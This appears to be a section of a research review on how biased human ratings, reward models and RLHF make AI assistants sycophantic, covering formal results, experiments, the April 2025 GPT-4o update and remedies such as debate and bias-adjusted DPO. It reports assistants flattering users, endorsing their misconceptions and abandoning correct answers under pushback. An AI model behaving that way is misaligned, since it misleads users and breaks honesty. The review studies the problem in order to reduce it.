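These studies make it likely that people prefer answers that agree with them, but don't show which of the possible causes is responsible. For example, someone who has quarrelled with a friend usually believes that she was right and also wants to have been right, so any of these causes could explain why she rates a supportive answer highly.

If asymmetric updating helps explain why people rate agreeing answers more highly, the rating gap should be larger among people who discount contradiction more. Researchers could test this by measuring how the same people update and how they rate answers. The experiments above can't test it because they didn't measure how much weight each person gave to agreement and to contradiction.

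Naveed and Fain collected some of the data needed for such a test. They recorded participants' opinions and confidence before and after every discussion, along with their ratings. Participants changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default, although the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. Participants also gave the accuracy-first version lower ratings, but this comparison doesn't show that the people who lost confidence were the ones who gave low ratings. Even if they were, researchers can't measure asymmetry from a loss of confidence without knowing how strong the arguments were.

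In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues where some participants thought the reply came from a person, supportive replies had a larger effect on how right people felt if they perceived the adviser as objective. This could happen without bias, because it makes sense to give more weight to a source you trust. It is also unclear which perception caused the other, because people who already felt they were right might have considered a supportive adviser objective for that reason.

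A proper test would need many ratings from each person. Chen and colleagues randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and used each half to estimate how strongly that person rewarded features such as length. Although people seemed to differ in stable ways, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. With a median of six conversations per person, the combined estimate would have a reliability of about 0.04, so only about 4% of the variation in the estimates would reflect real differences between people.

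Unreliable measurements hide real relationships. Suppose that the true correlation between a person's asymmetry in updating and her agreement bonus is 0.5. Suppose also that researchers measure the asymmetry with a reliability of 0.5 and the bonus with a reliability of 0.04. They should expect

observed correlation = 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.04) ≈ 0.07

To have an 80% chance of detecting such a weak correlation, researchers would need about 1,600 participants. With 20 times as many conversations per person, the reliability of the bonus would rise to about 0.45 and the expected correlation to 0.24, so about 140 participants would be enough. Researchers could also get more information from each rating by choosing pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they agree with the rater.

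A correlation between discounting opposing evidence and preferring answers that agree would not show that one causes the other, since strong opinions might lead people to do both. To test for causation, researchers would have to change how much weight people give to opposing evidence and see whether their preference for agreeing answers also changed.

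## How biased ratings can make a model sycophantic

People's preference for answers that agree with them can affect an assistant only if the reward model learns that preference and the next training step optimizes for it. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when this makes an assistant more sycophantic. The result depends mainly on how often the assistant already agrees with users' false views and whether those answers tend to score higher than corrections.

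### Training as a reweighting of answers

When a user states or implies a false view, as in the question about seeing the Great Wall of China from the Moon, Shapira and colleagues mark each possible answer 1 if it endorses the view and 0 if it doesn't. A model's average mark on that prompt is therefore the probability that its answer endorses the view.

If RLHF perfectly maximised the average score minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model, each answer would end up with

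new probability = old probability × e^(strength × score) / average of e^(strength × score)

The strength of optimisation is 1/β, where β is the weight on the penalty. Dividing by the average over the starting model's answers makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false claim about the wall 40% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correction scores 0. With a strength of 2, the formula multiplies the probability of each agreeing answer by e^1, or 2.72, and that of each correction by 1, before the division. The model then agrees with probability

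(0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 64%

The calculation is shorter in log-odds. The log-odds of agreeing start at −0.41. Training adds the product of the strength and the lead in score, which is 1, so the log-odds rise to 0.59, a probability of 64%. A lead in score thus adds to the model's log-odds of agreeing, just as supporting evidence adds to a Bayesian's log-odds for a belief.

The table shows the effect of the same training on models that start with different rates of agreement.

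| How often the starting model agrees | After training, if agreeing answers score 0.5 higher | After training, if corrections score 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 64% | 20% |
| 90% | 96% | 77% |

Biased ratings don't change a model that never agrees with the user, because reweighting can't make an answer more common if its probability is zero, and they only slightly change a model that rarely agrees. Optimisation does not in itself produce sycophancy, since training that favours corrections makes agreement less common.

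The formula treats each prompt separately, unlike real training, where a model might learn from other prompts that agreement scores well and then start agreeing about the wall even if it never did before. Shapira and colleagues also assume a reward model trained on unlimited data, which they acknowledge real systems only approximate.

### Average scores and extreme scores

Agreeing answers normally vary in score, as corrections do. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in the general case,

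change in agreement = covariance of agreement and e^(strength × score) / average of e^(strength × score)

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers than corrections. In the worked case it is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.72 − 1), or about 0.41. Dividing by the average multiplier, 1.69, gives the rise of 24 percentage points. The theorem holds for any feature of an answer, so developers could use it to predict whether training will also make answers longer or more hedged.

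The condition is simpler if optimisation is weak. The multiplier is then close to 1 + strength × score, and agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than the others. The change in the share of answers that agree is roughly strength × share that agree × share that don't × difference in average score between the two groups. With a strength of 0.1, the model in the worked case would agree 1.2 percentage points more often.

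Average scores can mislead a developer who optimises strongly, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which agreement rises or falls depending on the strength of optimisation. To illustrate with numbers, suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are exceptionally clear, score 5. Agreeing answers then average 1 and corrections average 0.25. If 40% of answers agree at the start, that share rises to 43% at a strength of 0.25, but falls to 18% at a strength of 1 and below 1% at a strength of 2. Strong optimisation can also increase agreement when corrections have the higher average, if a few agreeing answers are so flattering that they outscore everything else.

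### From raters' choices to a lead in score

The lead comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the lead equals the raters' bias, measured as the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correction. Raters who chose agreeing answers 62% of the time would produce the lead of 0.5 in the worked case.

This measure compares whole answers, so it includes their quality as well as the agreement bonus. In the rater model described earlier, the correct answer about the wall still led by 0.6 after a mistaken rater gave the false one a bonus of 0.4. Training on such ratings with a strength of 2 would reduce agreement from 40% to 17%. Without the bonus, agreement would fall to 8%. Training would therefore make the assistant less sycophantic in both cases, but the bonus would leave it about twice as sycophantic as it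 would otherwise be.

Ratings make a model more sycophantic than it started only if the bonus for agreeing with a misconception outweighs the correction's advantage in quality. This is most likely when raters can't recognise the misconception, or when the correction is badly written.

Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing answers and two corrections, in which raters favour agreement by 0.32 on average but the best-fitting reward model scores the corrections 0.07 higher. The raters' preferences are circular. They choose one of the agreeing answers over the first correction 98% of the time, the first correction over the second 94% of the time, and the second correction over that same agreeing answer 64% of the time.

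They also prove a limit on how much such errors can distort the scores. If all the win rates are between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions miss them by two percentage points on average, the lead in score is at most 0.22 below raters' average log-odds. A strong bias in the ratings will therefore still appear in the scores, but a weak one may not.

### Choosing the best of several answers

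Best-of-N sampling can increase sycophancy without further training. Suppose a system generates four answers from the model that agrees 40% of the time, and agreeing answers always score highest. The system will return a correction only if all four answers are corrections, which has a probability of 0.6^4, or 13%, so it agrees 87% of the time. With 16 answers, it would agree more than 99.9% of the time.

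If corrections always scored highest, the system would agree only when all four answers agreed, which happens in 2.6% of cases (0.4^4). If the model never agreed, the system would have no agreeing answer to select.

The size of the lead makes no difference here. As long as every agreeing answer outscores every correction, a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10, because the system only looks at which answer comes first. In practice the scores overlap, and Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for this case too:

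change in agreement = N × covariance of agreement and (score rank)^(N − 1)

An answer's score rank is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than it does. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers makes answers at the very top of this ranking four times as common and halves the frequency of those in the middle. Answers that agree with the user become more common if they are overrepresented near the top.

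### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a test set released by Anthropic. Each prompt added some pressure from the user. In some, the user said they were unsure but suggested an answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user questioned an answer the assistant had already given. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

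Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user questioned an earlier answer, and similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Optimising for these scores would be expected to encourage mistakes on that minority of prompts.

The figure is uncertain because the two instructions may have changed more than agreement. The supportive answers may have been more encouraging or assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. They also tested only small public reward models, while commercial developers often use much larger ones.

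In a second experiment, the researchers divided the prompts by whether agreeing answers had scored higher, then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As N increased, that model agreed more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on the others. Because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, this result mainly confirms that a scoring advantage measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before, which is more informative, although it compares only one pair of models.

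### Optimising against Claude 2's preference model

Anthropic ran similar tests in 2023 on a commercial preference model, which is another name for a reward model. The company had used it to train its assistant Claude 2. The researchers measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- praising an argument more when the user says she likes it
- changing the answer to a factual question to suit the user's guess
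- repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem.

When Anthropic used best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the second and third kinds became less common. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the first and third kinds became more common, so optimising against the same preference model had opposite effects on the third kind, mistakes about poems. Anthropic concluded that the effects depend on the details of the method. The starting models and prompts also differed, and according to Shapira and colleagues' theorem, these affect the outcome as much as the scores do.

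The preference model may still have been biased even though sycophancy fell. The researchers made a less sycophantic version of it by starting each conversation it scored with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. The answers selected by the ordinary version were consistently more sycophantic than those selected by this one. This fits the case in which an agreement bonus weakens the correction without reversing it.

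Anthropic also had the preference model score replies to the 266 misconceptions that crowdworkers had judged. Replies that argued for the misconception outscored corrections without an explanation 95% of the time, but the preference model may have scored them higher for being more detailed. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the false replies, though on the hardest misconceptions the false replies scored higher 45% of the time.

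In a final test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic. Choosing a truthful reply whenever there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. So on roughly half of these misconceptions, a false reply scored higher than every truthful one available. The proportion would be much lower in ordinary use, because these were the hardest cases and the model had been told to be sycophantic.

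### Bias that the raters did not have

A reward model may also favour features that raters don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of AI answers: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The researchers used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, then compared the scores from four reward models with the choices of human judges. On average across the five features, the reward models favoured answers with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people, if anything, slightly disliked them (−0.12).

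But the large differences behind these averages were in jargon and vagueness, not flattery. To test sycophancy, the researchers used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The reward models chose the more sycophantic answer about as often as people did, or slightly less often.

Although the averages were similar, the reward models and the majority of human judges chose differently in 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, so choosing at random would have led to disagreement in about 50% of pairs. The reward models therefore matched people's overall tendency much better than their judgement of which answers were too sycophantic. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because there were only 100 pairs and three human judges for each.

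When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three general-purpose AI models to choose the better answer, the models chose the sycophantic one about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with AI models would remove the raters' personal beliefs from the process, but the AI judges could prefer sycophantic answers more strongly than the people they replaced.

The sycophantic answers in this experiment contained a lot of praise. One told a user that she was "absolutely right to ask about exercise". People who find such praise tiresome might still prefer an answer that politely confirms a false belief, so the experiment doesn't rule out an agreement bonus in human raters.

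### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial assistant followed a change in how OpenAI used ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

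OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had earlier said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

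An invented example shows how adding user feedback as a second signal could have this effect. Suppose corrections score 0.5 higher than agreeing answers on the main signal, agreeing answers score 1 higher than corrections on user feedback, and the total score is a weighted average of the two. Suppose also that the starting model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time and the optimisation strength is 2.

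| Weight on user feedback | Lead of agreeing answers in the total score | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | 20% |
| 20% | −0.2 | 31% |
| 50% | +0.25 | 52% |

Neither signal changes, and users are no more biased in the last row than in the first. Agreement increases because the main signal no longer outweighs the feedback. Developers who add a signal to make an assistant more pleasant can therefore increase sycophancy well before answers that agree with the user score higher overall.

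The thumbs also come from people rating their own conversations, which is the situation in which opposing beliefs are least likely to cancel.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like it. But the comparison relied partly on the same kind of feedback that the update had been trained to earn, so it was poorly suited to detecting whether the assistant had learned to please users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

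The episode is good evidence that developers can make an assistant noticeably more sycophantic by changing its later training. It is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish results for a version without the new signal. The ratings also don't show why users liked agreeable answers.

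### Sycophancy before any ratings

An assistant may also have learned to agree with users before its developers used any ratings. Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large language models agreed with a user's stated opinions after their initial training alone, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and several later ones that conflict. One early attempt to repeat it on OpenAI's models found little or no sycophancy before instruction training. More recent studies variously trace the behaviour to the initial training on text, to training on example answers, or to preference training.

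Imitation of human writing is a plausible reason for the earliest kind of sycophancy, because a writer's stated opinion helps predict what comes next. Someone who has just described her conservative views will probably express another. Similarly, an answer that a text attributes to a professor is more likely to be right. A model that uses these clues predicts text well, but it will also repeat a user's mistakes.

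Training a model on example answers to teach it to follow instructions could also make it sycophantic, because it may learn to treat a user's "I think the answer is B" as a request rather than as evidence.

#### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao and colleagues suggest that studies disagree partly because they count how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a user's wrong suggestion lowers two models' log-odds for the right answer by 2. A model that started at 1 will switch to the wrong answer, but one that started at 3 will not. Later training often makes models more confident, so a trained assistant may change its answer less often even though the user influences it just as much.

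*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions to measure both the influence of suggested answers and the models' initial confidence in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every model that had received only the initial training already deferred to such claims and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, so human ratings can't have caused this behavior. The paper cites another study in which a model began to respond to suggested answers within the first few billion words or word fragments of its initial training.

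In another test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative. The models with only initial training mostly kept their answers, but every later version abandoned correct answers more often than the model it came from, at every level of initial confidence. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. A Bayesian would give up low-confidence answers more readily, so Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance rather than a response to evidence.

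Preference training doesn't fully explain that result, because developers had trained some of the later versions only on example answers. In those models, at least, the habit of giving way began earlier.

#### How much preference training adds

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) estimated each stage's contribution more directly. They tested three open models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a version from every stage. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic answers across the three models.

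| Test | After initial training | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Endorses an opinion that suits the user | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates or spares the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The two large increases came when developers trained the models on example answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

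Yang and colleagues emphasise that, before preference training, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had afterwards. This figure somewhat understates the contribution of preference training, because the opinion questions offered two choices, and a model that ignored the user would still agree with them about half the time. One model's score on these questions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. If we count only agreement above 50%, that model had 83% of its later sycophancy before preference training.

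Two of the models went through a further stage of training before their final version, with verifiable rewards on tasks that a program can check. During that stage, one model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, a larger increase than any model showed during preference training. Human ratings don't obviously explain this increase.

The first row of the table also seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, because the models gave up correct answers most often when they had only initial training, but the two tests differed. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, and had an AI judge mark the models' free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and measured the probabilities the models gave to fixed answer options. A model with only initial training may keep its answer after a plain objection but give it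 up in a long argument.

Yang and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data by identifying a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model, then measuring how strongly each dataset activated it. The four datasets that activated it most strongly were all collections of example answers. In two of the three models, preference data activated it about as strongly on average as example answers did, but there was much less preference data. The researchers acknowledge that these measurements suggest a cause but don't prove one.

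#### Starting point and amplification

These results fit Shapira and colleagues' theory better than they first appear to. Optimisation can make a model agree more often only if it already agrees sometimes, so the model must first learn to agree in earlier training. If preference training then barely changes how often it agrees, the ratings probably favoured agreeing answers and corrections about equally on those prompts. That is still a failure of the ratings, since ratings that reliably favoured corrections should have reduced sycophancy. Anthropic made this argument about Claude 2, which was sycophantic before reinforcement learning and remained so afterwards.

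The small effect in three open models may not apply to commercial assistants. Those models' developers used DPO or a similar method for preference training, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including feedback from its own users. Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, so its sudden change more likely came from differences in post-training than from anything it learned from its pretraining text.

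Human preferences may also have entered through the example answers. OpenAI says existing models write some of the answers it uses for this stage. If developers trained those models on human ratings, a preference for agreement could pass to a new model before anyone rated the new model's answers. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the resulting sycophancy would then count as an effect of the example answers.

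Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues varied the ratings, so their comparisons of versions of a finished model can't show how much of its sycophancy comes from biased ratings. A direct test would be to train the same starting model twice with the same method and prompts, once on ratings that contain an agreement bonus and once on ratings of the same answers by people who know the facts. The difference in sycophancy between the two resulting models would show how much the biased ratings contributed.

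## Ways to reduce the bias in raters, data and training

In the earlier model, a rater might favour an answer that agrees with her for four reasons: she may be honestly mistaken, give opposing evidence too little weight, check agreeing answers less thoroughly, or enjoy being told she is right. Helping raters judge better can address some of these causes directly. Developers can also change the data or the training without knowing the cause, but then they need some other way to tell a biased preference from a justified one.

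### Paying raters for accuracy

A developer can mix comparisons with a known correct answer into raters' ordinary work and pay a bonus for each one they get right. The bonus discourages raters from choosing an answer because it pleases them and encourages them to check both answers properly. It does not correct a sincere false belief unless it prompts the rater to look up the facts.

The incentive is also easy to make too small. Suppose 5% of comparisons are tests, a correct choice on a test earns $1, and the rater can't tell which comparisons are tests. She thinks the correction is 60% likely to be right but would rather choose the answer that agrees with her. Choosing that answer costs her an average of 5% × $1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or one cent. Thaler's participants still favoured their own side when he paid them for accuracy, but they also stood to lose very little.

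Paying raters for matching the majority would be cheaper because the developer would not need to know the correct answers. But if most raters believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the few who know it isn't would lose money by saying so.

### Reasons against one's own view, and fact-checking

If a rater looks for faults mainly in answers she disagrees with, the developer can require her to name the strongest objection to each answer before choosing. In the earlier example, both answers had the same flaw, but she checked the one she agreed with once and the other up to five times, and chose the one she agreed with 77% of the time. Checking it up to twice would reduce this to 66%, and up to five times would reduce it to 50%. Edwards and Smith's experiment showed that people search for faults unequally, but it did not test whether an instruction like this would stop them.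 The extra checks take time, and a rater who has always heard that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may not know any objection to list.

Of the remedies for raters, access to a search engine or a fact-checking tool deals most directly with honest mistakes, because it supplies the outside information that a mistaken rater needs. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in its misconceptions experiment not to check facts elsewhere, so their mistakes don't show how well raters would do with such tools. Fact-checking takes time, and it can't settle questions of value.

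If the tool is an AI system, it may also be wrong, and raters may believe it. This is one reason researchers have studied debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. The researchers hope that a false claim will be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent points out its weaknesses.

### Debate between two AI systems

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 human judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half doubted it. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Each judge first said whether a claim was true, then either questioned two AI debaters over three rounds or consulted a single AI adviser,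 and then answered again. The adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, so it was wrong about half the time.

| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Doubted the consensus | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges who accepted the consensus were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single adviser. For judges who doubted it, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

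Much of debate's overall advantage came from fewer judges abandoning correct answers. Among judges who began highly confident in a correct answer, 13% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 27% after talking to the adviser. Among those who began highly confident in a wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after talking to the adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. Ratings from confident, mistaken judges would do the most harm in training, and two thirds of these judges kept their wrong answer after a debate.

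The comparison also depends on how often the adviser was wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' results, judges were correct in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If people responded to its arguments in the same way, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have led to more correct judgments than debate. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how reliable a single adviser would be.

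*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. By design, about half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the judges chose between two statements, so random guessing alone would have raised the debate group's accuracy to about 50%. With only about 100 people per condition, the nine-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups could also be due to chance.

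Combining the votes of several people who had judged the debates gave the best results. Weighted voting raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing, so a developer could skip this step. But these groups came from a sample in which about half the people were mistaken, and voting would help less if most raters shared the same false belief.

Debate takes a lot of raters' time. Each task in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes, so one such judgement for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would take around 6,000 hours. AI judges would save much of that time, but the evidence for them is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that, after a debate, AI judges given human-like descriptions and beliefs were more accurate than people (78.5% against 70.1%). Carro and colleagues found that debate improved GPT-5.2's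 accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models they tested without assigned beliefs showed no significant gain.

### Hiding the user's view

A developer can also hide the user's opinion from raters. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure you can see the Great Wall from the Moon. Can you?" The developer deletes the first sentence, generates answers to the remaining question, and asks a rater to compare them. The rater can't favour an answer for supporting the user, because she doesn't know what the user thinks. Before training the reward model, the developer restores the deleted sentence and adds a copy of the comparison in which the user holds the opposite opinion. The preferred answer is the same in both versions, so agreement with the user no longer predicts the rater's choice.

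Deleting the user's opinion from the conversation shown to a rater removes the rater's wish to please the user, but not the rater's preference for answers that match their own beliefs. It can't work when users rate their own conversations, or when the question itself assumes a false view, as in "Why can you see the wall from the Moon?" Some opinions are also context that the answer should take into account, such as a user's preference for vegetarian food.

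Bharadwaj and colleagues tested another way of adding comparisons. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a particular fault, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and trained the reward model to prefer the winning answer to the rewritten one. The reward model then disagreed with most human judges 22.8 percentage points less often on vague answers, but its disagreement rate on sycophantic answers rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

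Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did. With 100 test pairs, the rise could also be noise. Either way, adding examples against sycophancy did not bring the reward models closer to human judgement.

### Approval from both sides

When raters disagree about values, the developer can recruit people with opposed views and require an answer to satisfy both groups. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* gives a rule for this. The developer first discards any answer if another one has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The developer then chooses the remaining answer whose approval differs least between the two sides. In the survey, the chosen answer was most often the balanced one.

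One way to score answers for a reward model is to use the lower of the two sides' approval ratings. With the survey's averages, a one-sided answer would score 0.47 or 0.48 and a balanced one 0.68. Those scores would stay the same if nine in ten raters were conservative, whereas an ordinary average would favour the conservative answer. Using the lower rating therefore protects against a politically unbalanced panel, whatever made raters prefer their own side.

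This approach takes considerable work because the developer has to ask each rater's position on every issue and obtain enough ratings from both sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* collected evaluations from about 19 people for each of its 1,600 answers. It used them to evaluate existing models and did not train one, so it is unclear whether an assistant trained this way would become less sycophantic.

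The researchers limited the rule to questions of value. If half the raters believed that the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, an answer presenting both views as reasonable might get more equal approval from the two groups than a correct answer would.

### Recording what raters believe

For factual questions, a developer can ask raters what they believe before showing them any answers, then compare how raters with opposite beliefs judge the same pair of answers. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both asked about beliefs first, which adds only a question or two to each task.

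In the rater model, the correct answer leads by 0.6 among people who believe the wall is visible and by 1.4 among people who know it isn't. If both groups give their own view the same bonus, that bonus is half the difference between the two leads, or 0.4. With 500 ratings from each group, the 95% margin of error on the bonus would be about 0.14.

The assumption of equal bonuses may be wrong, because people who know the answer may also be better at recognising a well-argued response. The method also can't be used to tell which of the four causes produced the bonus. It needs raters on both sides, because if everyone believes the wall is visible, there is no group to compare them with.

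Measuring how often raters agree doesn't solve this last problem, because agreement is calculated from their votes, and Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes can't reveal a shared bias.

The developer can avoid this problem by having a few raters check the facts before judging. If the correct answer leads by 1 among these raters and by 0.6 among ordinary raters, the shared bonus is 0.4. Ferrara and colleagues suggest a similar method, which estimates the shared bias from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased.

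### A penalty for agreeing with false views

Developers can also leave the ratings alone and change how the assistant learns from them. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change to RLHF that would stop it from increasing sycophancy. They require the trained model to agree with a false view no more often than the starting model did. Among the models that meet this limit, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training.

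The model agreed with the false claim about the wall 40% of the time before training and 64% afterwards. The divergence from the ordinary result measures both how far the total share of agreeing answers has moved and how far the proportions have shifted among the agreeing answers and among the corrections. The limit applies only to the total share, so the closest model that meets it keeps the proportions within each group and lowers the total from 64% to 40%, the highest share the limit allows.

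To do this, one multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Ordinary training already multiplies each probability by e^(strength × score), so the extra factor amounts to subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every agreeing answer:

penalty = (1 / strength) × log(average of e^(strength × score) for agreeing answers / average of e^(strength × score) for corrections)

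Both averages are over the starting model's answers. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the example, the strength is 2, agreeing answers score 0.5 and corrections score 0. The penalty is therefore ½ × log(2.72 / 1), or 0.5, which exactly cancels the agreeing answers' lead.

When scores vary within each group, the penalty can differ from the gap between the averages. In the earlier example with a few exceptionally clear corrections, agreeing answers scored 0.75 higher on average. The penalty would be 0.53 at a strength of 0.25, but zero at a strength of 1, because the clear corrections already make agreement less common.

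Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false view, because calculating a separate one for every prompt would take a lot of computation. The single penalty prevents agreement from rising on average, though agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

The penalty requires a program that detects agreement, such as another language model or a small classifier. If the detector misses subtle endorsements, training may teach the assistant to endorse false views subtly.

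The penalty also doesn't remove the agreement bonus. In the earlier example of a mistaken rater, training reduced agreement to 17%, compared with 8% without her bonus. Because agreement fell even with her bonus, the penalty would be zero and the assistant would stay at 17%. For the same reason, the penalty can't reduce sycophancy that the model learned before RLHF.

Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction is the smallest one that meets the limit, but they did not train a model with it. The closest test is in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model and lower the score accordingly. Optimising for the corrected scores made several open models less sycophantic. This supports the use of a penalty, but it doesn't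 show that the smallest penalty preserves more of what is useful in the ratings.

### Estimating each annotator's bias

Ferrara and colleagues' method, bias-adjusted direct preference optimisation (BA-DPO), corrects for bias comparison by comparison. The developer names a feature, such as length, and the training program estimates how strongly each annotator favours it while it trains the assistant:

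P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality lead of A + annotator's bias × difference in the feature))

The difference is 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. The estimated bias changes how much the assistant learns from each choice. Suppose the assistant's training so far gives two answers equal scores. Ordinary DPO would give a comparison between them a weight of 0.5, whichever answer won. If the annotator has a bias of 1 towards long answers, BA-DPO gives the comparison a weight of 0.27 when she picks the longer answer and 0.73 when she picks the shorter one, because a choice that goes against her bias is better evidence of quality.

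BA-DPO assumes that an annotator's bias is the same size in every comparison and that a program can detect the feature. Since votes can't reveal the part of the bias that annotators share, the developer has to decide how often the trained assistant should show the feature. By default, the method leaves that rate roughly where it was before preference training.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this on two models. When simulated annotators favoured certain first names, ordinary DPO raised the smaller model's use of women's names from 50% to 96%. Across both models and both kinds of name bias, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of such shifts. When 227 real annotators favoured long answers, BA-DPO removed about half the length that DPO had added. This result is harder to judge because longer answers are sometimes better.

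In a third test, DPO hardly changed how often the models used formatting, so Ferrara and colleagues measured how much better each trained model predicted annotators' choices when the answers differed in formatting. In the smaller model, BA-DPO reduced this advantage from 6.6 percentage points to almost zero.

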